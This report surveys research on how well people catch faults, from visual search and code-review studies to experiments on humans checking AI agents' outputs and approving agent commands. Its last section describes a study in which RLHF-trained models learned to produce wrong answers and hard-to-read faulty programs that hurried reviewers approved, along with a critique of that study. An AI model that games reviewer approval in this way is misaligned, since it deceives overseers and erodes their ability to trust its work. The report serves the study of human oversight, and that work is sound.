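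A second reader can catch what the first one misses if they miss different things. In the 2010 experiments, two people separately checked the same sequence of bags. The rate at which both missed a weapon was only slightly lower than the individual miss rate, because the extra errors at low prevalence tended to be on the same bags. If their errors had been independent, two people who each missed 40% of the weapons would both have missed only 16%. The overlap could have arisen if both people had started to need stronger evidence before reporting a weapon, since both would then miss the weapons that are hardest to recognise.

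When targets are common, a person's misses on repeated looks are closer to independent. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed people each display twice, at random points in the sequence. Half of the displays had a T hidden among Ls. Most misses were random. When the T was in a crowded cluster, people missed it 31% of the time, and about 30% of those misses behaved as if the same person would miss the T in that display again. At these rates, a second look would reduce the miss rate to about 16%, compared with 10% if every miss were random.

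Each of these people did both readings, and two different people might miss fewer of the same faults. But some faults are hard for everyone. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with defects planted in agents' code, only 8% of participants repaired the defect in one task. Two such people working independently would have only about a 15% chance of catching it between them. A second reader would help more if their knowledge differed from the first reader's.

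### Planting faults

Another approach is to make targets more common. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage at 2% prevalence without feedback. The researchers occasionally inserted a burst of 40 images, half containing a target, and told people whether each answer was right. Misses at 2% prevalence fell to the level seen at 50%, but false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, with airport screeners and with specialists who check cervical cells, found that bursts also improved d′. The effect wears off after a few dozen images.

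Chen and Howe wanted a longer-lasting effect without extra work, so they compared two ways to use the same reading time in simulated cancer screening. In double reading, two people judged every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person judged each image first, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a planted target. These catch trials raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. People knew about them in advance and got feedback on them.

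In the first experiment, where the target was a faint letter T, catch trials probably produced more hits than double reading, and there was weak evidence of better sensitivity (d′). In the second, the target was a blurred, tumour-like disc that was easy to confuse with the background. Hits rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ was no better. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. The study had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a small improvement. But raising prevalence seems to be least useful when sound and faulty items look alike, as they often do in agents' work.

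Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, ran four experiments in which they added planted targets to a search task. In the first, 102 students searched 250 ordinary displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. Another 50 displays, scattered among these, always contained a T, and after each one the students saw where it was. The extra displays helped the students find more of the real targets, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Bunching the extra displays in the middle, with a target in half of them, worked about as well.

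The second experiment added another target, the letter O, and varied the proportion of Ts to Os among the planted targets. The more often a letter was planted, the more people improved at finding it. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os.

In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked people's eye movements. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68% to about 76%, but people did not inspect more objects before giving up. They looked sooner at objects that resembled the letter they had seen most often among the planted targets. In the final experiment, some people did not get the feedback but still got better at finding the frequently planted letter, which suggests the main benefit came from expecting more targets of that kind.

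Feedback seems to help here, although Caruso and colleagues found that it makes people more cautious. The effect probably depends on which items get feedback. Feedback on every item teaches people that targets are rare, while feedback only on planted targets reminds them that targets exist and shows them what they look like.

Airport scanners already do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons into real bags and notifying the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. Someone could plant faults in agents' outputs in the same way and also use them to estimate the reader's hit rate, but this would mainly help readers find faults like the planted ones. Anyone who understands a fault well enough to plant it in dozens of outputs can often write an automatic test for it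 too. Planted faults are therefore most useful for kinds of fault that people can recognise but tests cannot detect, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the data.

### Changing the question or the reader

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the object most similar to the target in every display, instead of saying whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. At an airport, this method would mean stopping every bag, because screeners would pick an object in each one. When other researchers also asked people whether the object they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

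This could still be practical for agents' outputs, because checking a suspicious passage takes less work than searching a suitcase. A reader could name the most doubtful claim in each report, and someone else could check it against its source. The same reader would then not have to give a verdict, which is the step where the effect returned. But this adds work for every report, including the sound ones, and none of these experiments tested it on text.

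Choosing reviewers carefully may also help. In Peltier and Becker's study, how well people found common targets correlated at 0.67 with how well they found rare ones, far higher than the correlation for the vigilance test. A team could therefore test potential reviewers on a small batch of outputs, half of them faulty, instead of waiting for hundreds of real outputs.

### Inspection in factories

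Factory inspection is closer to everyday work than laboratory search is, and inspectors usually know what defects to look for. Judi See's *Visual Inspection: A Review of the Literature* (2012), written for Sandia National Laboratories, reports typical miss rates of 20% to 30%.

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports a test of 82 inspectors of precision parts for nuclear weapons. They examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. Their d′ was about 1.4, the same as for the imagined reviewer of 970 agent outputs, but they were much more willing to reject. With their threshold, the reviewer would find 17 of the 20 faults instead of 8, but would raise about 330 false alarms instead of 48.

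The experiment also tested using the inspectors' confidence to choose which parts to inspect again, but this was not an effective way to improve accuracy. This is a reason not to send a second reader only the outputs that the first reader feels unsure about, since the first reader can be confident about an output whose fault they never noticed.

### Faults nobody was looking for

One reason to read without a checklist is that the reader might notice something nobody had thought to look for. The best-known experiment on this is discouraging. Wolfe and two colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. Each scan was a stack of images, and the researchers had added a picture of a black gorilla to five images in one stack. Only four radiologists reported it. The others showed inattentional blindness, which is failing to notice something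 in plain view because one's attention is on something else.

But the radiologists were looking for a specific thing, so they were more like people working from a checklist than people reading holistically. Lauren Williams and colleagues tested a broader instruction in *The invisible breast cancer* (2021). They first asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans, the last of which contained a large breast tumour, and 66% missed the tumour. In a follow-up, they asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed it.

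This is good evidence for giving at least one reader a broad task, but it does not show that such a reader would notice something unfamiliar. Every radiologist knows what a breast tumour looks like, and the gorilla experiment had no group with a broader task. Similarly, METR's reviewers were already checking for cheating when they noticed the GitHub solutions.

A broad search can also become narrow once the reader has found something. Radiologists who find one abnormality are more likely to miss another in the same image, an effect called satisfaction of search. Wolfe explains that stopping too soon is only one of several causes. The first find can also use up attention or draw it towards similar-looking things. A reader who finds a missing test in an agent's code change should therefore note it down and then read the rest as if nothing had turned up. Planted faults could narrow the search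 in the same way, so it is better to leave them out when looking for new kinds of fault.

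## Studies of code review between human programmers

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how well programmers check each other's code by reading it. Unlike most of the experiments on attention, these studies use text, and in some, researchers planted faults so they could count what reviewers missed. But nearly all the reviewers read more slowly than someone taking a quick look at an agent's output.

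### From formal inspection to a quick look

The most formal kind of review is the inspection that Fagan described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), based on his work at IBM. The four participants were a moderator, usually from another project, and the programmers responsible for the design, the code and the tests. Working alone, they first studied the material, checklists and a ranking of the errors found in recent inspections. Then they met, and one of them talked the others through the program, covering every branch at least once. At the meeting, the group only looked for errors and left the solutions for later.

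Fagan recommended a rate of about 125 lines of code an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, with no session longer than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At those rates, four people spend a combined total of almost six hours on 100 lines. One person working alone who reads 100 lines in five minutes, as in the string function example, goes eight times as fast as the meeting.

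At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program's design and code found 82% of all errors found by the end of the program's first six months in use. The inspections came before testing, so this figure includes many errors that tests would have caught and is not a conditional catch rate. Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are meetings led by the code's author, without set roles or a checklist. Inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code from walk-throughs. The two methods differ in so many ways that the checklist may have contributed little to this reduction.

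Most teams now use a much lighter form of review. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), define modern code review as informal, regular and done with a software tool. The author uploads a change, and colleagues read it at their own desks and attach comments to particular lines. Brief inspection of a complete agent output is lighter still, so its detection rates are probably lower than those in the studies below.

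### What reviewers report

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sorted the findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 by university students. They separated functional defects, which can make a program fail when it runs, from evolvability defects, such as uninformative names and duplicated code, which make the code harder to understand or change. Excluding findings that turned out not to be defects, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned evolvability. In both settings the programmers had tested the code before the review, much as an agent's change has usually passed tests before a person reads it.

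Other projects show a similar pattern. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects and found about three maintainability changes for every functional one. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft and found that 29% suggested code improvements and 14% pointed out defects. Most of the 78 defect comments concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Only six were about high-level problems and five about security.

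One reason to have a person look for maintainability problems is that tests cannot detect them. These problems also cost money if the code stays in use. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing, in which adding features to the badly structured one took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. However, *What are code reviews really good for?* quotes a study of seven open-source projects in which software could have accurately detected 38% of the defects that reviewers found. It makes sense to run such tools first, so that the reader doesn't spend a brief inspection on problems like indentation.

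Reviewers also raise fewer false alarms when any real flaw counts as a correct finding. In 130 inspection sessions that Mäntylä and Lassenius describe, 22% of the findings were false positives, compared with six in seven flags in the example of the 970 agent outputs.

However, these counts don't show how many functional defects the reviewers missed. Testing may have left few to find, but Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest that this is not the only reason reviewers found few. Developers complained that some colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy, and in a survey of 873 programmers, finding defects was the task that required the deepest understanding of the change. Researchers can measure the misses only if they know which faults are in the code.

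### Speed and position

The best evidence on reading speed comes from the Personal Software Process, a training scheme in which programmers review their own work and record every defect. Reading speed had a significant effect on the share of defects they removed, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. Programmers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. They reviewed it before testing and knew what it was meant to do, so someone reading unfamiliar code six times as fast should expect to find a smaller share.

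A file's position in a review is also linked to how many comments it receives. Tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the change and whether the file was a test. But *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that comments measure how active reviewers are, not how many faults they find.

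Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment too. They gave 106 people, mostly software developers, a change of five files, each about 50 lines long, and planted one fault in the first file and another in the last. One fault gave customers at membership level 2 no discount, although the comment above the code specified 10%. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK. The researchers swapped the positions of the two files for about half of the participants.

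Participants found the discount fault 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% of the time when it was in the last. For the shipping fault, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for almost nine minutes and the last for six. About three-quarters did not believe that position had affected their results, so reviewers may not correct for the effect of file order by themselves.

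The effect of file position could be worse for a quick reader. The researchers excluded people who had spent less than ten minutes and left no remarks, and they expected position to matter more in larger changes. A simple precaution is to put the riskiest file first. Two people reading the same output could also start from opposite ends. Reversing the order did not help in the English breast screening trial, but each woman's mammograms were a separate case. A person reviewing a code change has to remember the earlier files to understand the later ones.

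In the same data, 26 of the 106 participants found both faults and 30 found neither. Those numbers would be about 25 and 29 if finding one fault were unrelated to finding the other, so a test with only one or two planted faults would do little to identify good reviewers. Search experiments found stable differences between people, but they measured each person over many trials.

### Reading with and without a list

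Experiments have often found that checklists make little difference, although Fagan considered them important. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students look for faults in written specifications of what a program should do. Some students read ad hoc (without any particular method), some used a checklist, and others followed a scenario, a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. Each member of a scenario team received a different scenario.

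Students with a checklist found no more faults than those reading ad hoc. Students with scenarios found more, and they were no worse at finding faults outside their own scenario. Porter and Votta saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers, but Pierfrancesco Fusaro, Filippo Lanubile and Giuseppe Visaggio (1997) repeated it independently and found no advantage for scenarios. Studies of checklists also conflict. One experiment with undergraduates found that a checklist helped them find more faults and halved their false positives, while another with students found no significant difference.

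A more recent experiment separates the effect of a checklist from the effect of telling reviewers what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, and told them to assume it had passed all its tests. The code had two security faults. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

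| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security problems made them much more likely to find the planted faults. The checklists added no measurable benefit, even though both contained items that pointed to those faults, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. With the instruction, the detection rate for the weak algorithm roughly tripled. Braz and colleagues say that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

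One reviewer who missed the password leak said they had been concentrating on structure and readability. This seems to be common. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they focus on during review, only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Without a checklist, then, reviewers look for the kinds of problems they are used to looking for, which for many programmers means untidy code, rather than for every kind of problem.

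It is less clear whether the instruction made reviewers better at recognising faults or only more willing to report them. The experiment provides no false alarm rate because nobody reviewed a version of the code without security faults. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to look for security faults in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the reviewers who seemed better may only have been more willing to report faults.

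### A second look for something specific

A reader could follow an open-ended reading with a second one that has a particular concern in mind. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested something similar in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They asked 146 people to do an ordinary review of about 140 lines of code, then told them it contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

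Reviewers saw one of two versions of the code, both of which failed to check user input. The first version put the user's text straight into a database command, a well-known mistake that allows SQL injection attacks. The second let users gain an advantage by entering a negative quantity. On the first reading, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the first fault, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the second. After the warning, another 13 people found the first fault and seven found the second, bringing the totals to 81% and 32%.

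No group reread the code without the warning, so some of that gain may have come from the second reading. The warning was also stronger than a reviewer of agents' work would normally get, since it said there was definitely something to find. Still, most of those who missed the SQL injection at first but found it later said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on their first reading. Nobody who had missed it then found it on the second reading. This looks like the narrowing of attention that radiologists showed when they searched only for lung nodules. However, people had little reason to report an ordinary bug after hearing about a vulnerability, and some mistook the bug for the vulnerability. Fregnan and colleagues describe another experiment in which reviewers saw a comment pointing out one type of bug. The comment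 did not make them overlook other types, and it reminded them of bugs they don't usually look for.

Given this conflict, it is sensible to do the open-ended reading first and write down the findings before looking for anything specific. A team could also give each reader a different concern for the second reading, as in the scenario experiments. One reader might look for security problems and another for mishandled errors.

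### Which faults readers miss

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that readers do best with faults visible in the text, worse with faults that require working out what the code does when it runs, and worst with faults spread over several files.

Reviewers can miss a fault even when it is visible in the code. Most reviewers found the SQL injection without a prompt, but 79% missed the weak algorithm in an ordinary review, although its name was there on a single line. About half of the reviewers found each of Fregnan and colleagues' two faults, even though this required working through an example, such as a customer at level 2. A fault is easy to find if the reader knows the pattern and is already looking for that sort of problem.

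Missing code seems to be especially hard to notice. In the version with the negative quantity, no line looked suspicious, and the reader had to imagine someone entering a number that made no sense. Fagan's checklists had a separate group of questions about what might be missing from a design, such as whether it checked all possible input values. Such questions might have helped here, but the 2022 experiment did not test this, because both of its faults involved something present in the code.

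More time may help reviewers find some faults but not others. In the 2022 experiment, people who took longer were more likely to find the password leak, which required them to work out what the program wrote to the log. They were not reliably more likely to find the weak algorithm, which depended on recognising it. But in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, time was not clearly related to finding either fault, although both required some reasoning. In both studies, people chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may just have been more conscientious.

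Evidence is scarcest for faults spread across files. Fregnan and colleagues deliberately put their faults in unrelated files. They cite an experiment by Tobias Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with better working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) found more of the faults spread over different parts of the code. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other faults. This suggests that the difficulty lies in remembering one part while reading another, which is hard to do in a quick skim.

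Software can also easily find many of the faults that reviewers find most easily. A test of each membership level would reveal the missing discount, and security scanners can recognise SQL injection and outdated algorithms. But a test will reveal a problem such as the password leak only if someone thinks to inspect the log. In an ordinary review, 3% of reviewers found the leak after being told that the tests had passed, so this figure is close to a conditional catch rate for a silent defect. It is far below the 39% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where participants could also run the code. For security faults, at least, an unprompted reading may add very little after the other checks.

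### When the author is an agent

These percentages are unlikely to hold for agents' code. Detection ranged from 3% to 65% in ordinary reviews, depending mainly on the fault, and the researchers often chose faults that human programmers commonly make, while agents may make different ones. The reviewers were also volunteers reading short, self-contained pieces of code they had never seen, whereas a maintainer knows the project but may have to review a much larger change.

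Reviewing an agent's work could be harder than reviewing a person's because no colleague understands it. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review is understanding the reason for the change, and that they often ask the author in person. A reviewer can question an agent too, but its explanation may be wrong. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mainly because it goes deeper. If agents write most of a project, fewer people will know any of its files well.

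Fagan found that programmers who saw their own errors soon after an inspection usually made fewer of them later in the same project. An agent that starts each run afresh won't improve in this way unless someone adds what the reviewer found to its instructions, training or the tests.

The effects of position and instructions are more likely to apply to agent outputs, because they depend on how people read. Varying which file a reader starts with, or ending an open-ended reading with one specific question, takes almost no effort.

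## Experiments with people reviewing agents' work

Studies of human programmers provide only indirect evidence of how well people check an agent's work. Three experiments from 2026 measured this directly. In two of them, people judged finished outputs, and in the third, they approved or refused single commands while an agent was working.

### Code that passes its checks

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects. The researchers also recorded what participants did before they accepted the code. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that failed the supplied checks. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

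In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks, but only some of that extra work could have exposed the defect.

| How far participants got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did any further checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
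| Repaired it | 26 |

The other two repairs did not happen this way. In 23 cases, participants' further checks were generic, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, where the program ignored refunds, such checks could easily miss the problem, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it too. A test with a charge and an equal refund reveals it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

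Most failures therefore came from not testing the right thing, although in five cases people had evidence of the defect and did not recognise it. Skimming a finished output to see whether it looks right is also a generic check. Reviewers would probably do better to pick one or two requirements and ask what input would break them.

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

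Participants also improved between rounds, from 28% to 51%. After the first round they saw how their three solutions had done, and one participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. In the second round participants aimed their checks better and recognised more of the defects, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

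For a reader who has no reason to suspect a hidden fault, 28% is probably a better estimate than the overall 39%. Even that may be too high for everyday work, because a third of the outputs in the experiment had a silent defect, and people miss more faults when faults are rare.

### Reading time and recent failures

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes would have doubled the detection rate.

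The individual tasks also show that time alone isn't enough. The billing task took 6.1 minutes on average, and 75% of participants repaired the defect. Another task was to merge overlapping classes in a gym's timetable, and the agent's code wrongly merged classes that were back to back. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on it, but only one of 12 repaired the defect. Across all six tasks, those that took longer did not have higher repair rates. To measure how much an extra minute helps, an experiment would have to assign reading times at random.

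Participants who repaired the defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading and thinking, which would fit the idea that careful reading helps, but they may also have been waiting for the agent to make the repair.

The order of the tasks seemed to matter too. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants repaired 12 of 24. When a correct output came in between, they repaired 1 of 11. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

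However, the one repair in 11 comes from only six people. Participants who got the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round repaired it about 40% of the time. If a failure gives people a temporary boost, their repair rate should fall back to about 40% when the boost wears off, not to 9%. Chance probably accounts for much of the gap. It would be premature to plant an obvious fault just before an important output to make the reader more alert.

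### Summaries of what the agent did

A reviewer can run code that an agent wrote, but a person checking an answer that an agent found by browsing the web often has only the answer and the transcript. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the browser.

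In the opening study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could step in while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

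Many participants found the transcript long and repetitive, and it could also be wrong. One person believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the agent had added only two. People also disagreed about what counted as a fault. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand and asked people whether the agent's answers were correct. Two of the three answers shown with each display were wrong.

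| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23) | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The requirements the answer must meet and the assumptions the agent made | 15 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, and a difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 could easily be due to chance. Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One said the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

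The aquarium task shows why this is a poor reason. A sensible plan is to look up the ticket prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of that plan could look the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. A reader can see from the plan that the method suits the question, but not whether each step worked. Someone who skims a transcript is probably prone to the same mistake, because the plan is the easiest part to understand.

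Hiding the agent's process also causes problems. Some participants caught errors by noticing that a step was missing. One saw that the agent had never read a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, which the question required. People using the Specification display felt cut off from the process and opened the full transcript eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart display and two for the Citation display.

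Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Links to evidence don't show this, because they lead only to pages the agent visited. A reader can confirm every linked fact and still not know whether the agent overlooked a better source.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification display with the full transcript. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click led to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each answer.

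Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display (37 of 48) and 73% with the old one (35 of 48). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy differed because they rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one.

When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. The links probably saved them some searching, but with so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

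The effect on confidence is more worrying. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Decision | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the ordinary display, people were less sure of their approvals when they were wrong than when they were right, so someone could have used low confidence ratings to choose which answers to check again. With the new display, people were just as sure when they were wrong. Each display had only 11 mistaken approvals, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

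The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed in the transcript to have met it, even if it had not. The ticks therefore did not help participants find errors that the transcript concealed. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and overlooked errors elsewhere. One accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

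The study may understate the benefits of the new display, because participants could use the browser to do the task themselves whichever display they had. It also did not test whether a list of requirements would work better without ticks, or with ticks from an independent check. Until someone tests this, a team that gives its readers a list with ticks should at least tell them where the ticks come from.

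Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were overconfident too. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. Seeing their own failures after the first round barely lowered their average confidence on these tasks, from 4.17 to 4.09.

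People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide to whether they had repaired the defect. The ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when people repaired it and 3.5 when they missed it. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed another, and they rated themselves an average of 0.9 points more thorough on the one they repaired. But people gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may itself make someone feel thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing a person's work with their own usual standard, since people who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others.

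The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and recorded their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measures reliably showed whether someone would repair or miss a defect.

As with the weapons-parts inspectors, confidence is a poor guide to which outputs need a second reader. The first reader could note what they checked, such as "I tried a charge with an equal refund", rather than how confident they are, so that a colleague can judge whether the check could have revealed a fault.

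### Approving single commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how people respond when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. Participants judged individual steps rather than whole outputs, but this is one of the few experiments that let us calculate a conditional catch rate for people working alongside an automatic check.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

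| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. The 5% rate is well under half their overall hit rate. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The commands that got past the classifier probably looked more harmless to people too.

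Because there were only six refusals, the true conditional catch rate could be from about 2% to 11%. At the measured rate, adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers also saw all the commands, but someone who saw only those the classifier let through would see far fewer dangerous ones and might be less alert.

The test did not measure false alarms, because every planted command was dangerous. The testers may have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment could not harm their own files. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

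Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the classifier by default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people stop reading such requests, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the related claim that the new system resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

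Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic also reports that ordinary users reject 39% of the whole-task plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. People may examine a whole piece of work more carefully than a fragment of it, but these rates alone don't show that.

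That may be true, but these percentages don't measure the share of faults that users caught. Most single actions are probably safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. Plans also differ from finished outputs because the agent hasn't yet had a chance to make mistakes in carrying them out. The figures do show that people don't approve everything automatically. To find out whether people notice more faults in plans than in single actions, researchers would have to plant similar faults in both and measure false alarms.

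### When approval becomes the reward

The faults in these experiments were either planted or ordinary mistakes. Reviewing could become harder if developers train a model on reviewers' approval, because the model might learn to produce faults that reviewers don't notice.

An early test of this idea used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the original model is trained to get higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

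For programs, the researchers replaced the predicted ratings with a simple rule, rewarding the model if its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule imitated a quick reviewer quite well, since its results matched a reviewer's verdicts almost as closely as two reviewers' verdicts matched each other.

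People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose from 41% to 65% for one version of the question-answering model, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Reduced effort does not explain the rise, because reviewers used the full three minutes for the answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones.

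The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Reviewers therefore relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages short, leaving the model without enough text to work out the answer in about 87% of cases. The model that assigned the rewards wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being right.

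Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question-answering setups, using the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the experiments with human reviewers. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

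*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers cut texts short to save computing power, and that real reviewers don't have time to check long passages. The second point is a fair description of a hurried reviewer, but it doesn't justify giving the model too little text to find the answer.

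The programming result has held up better. Training cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

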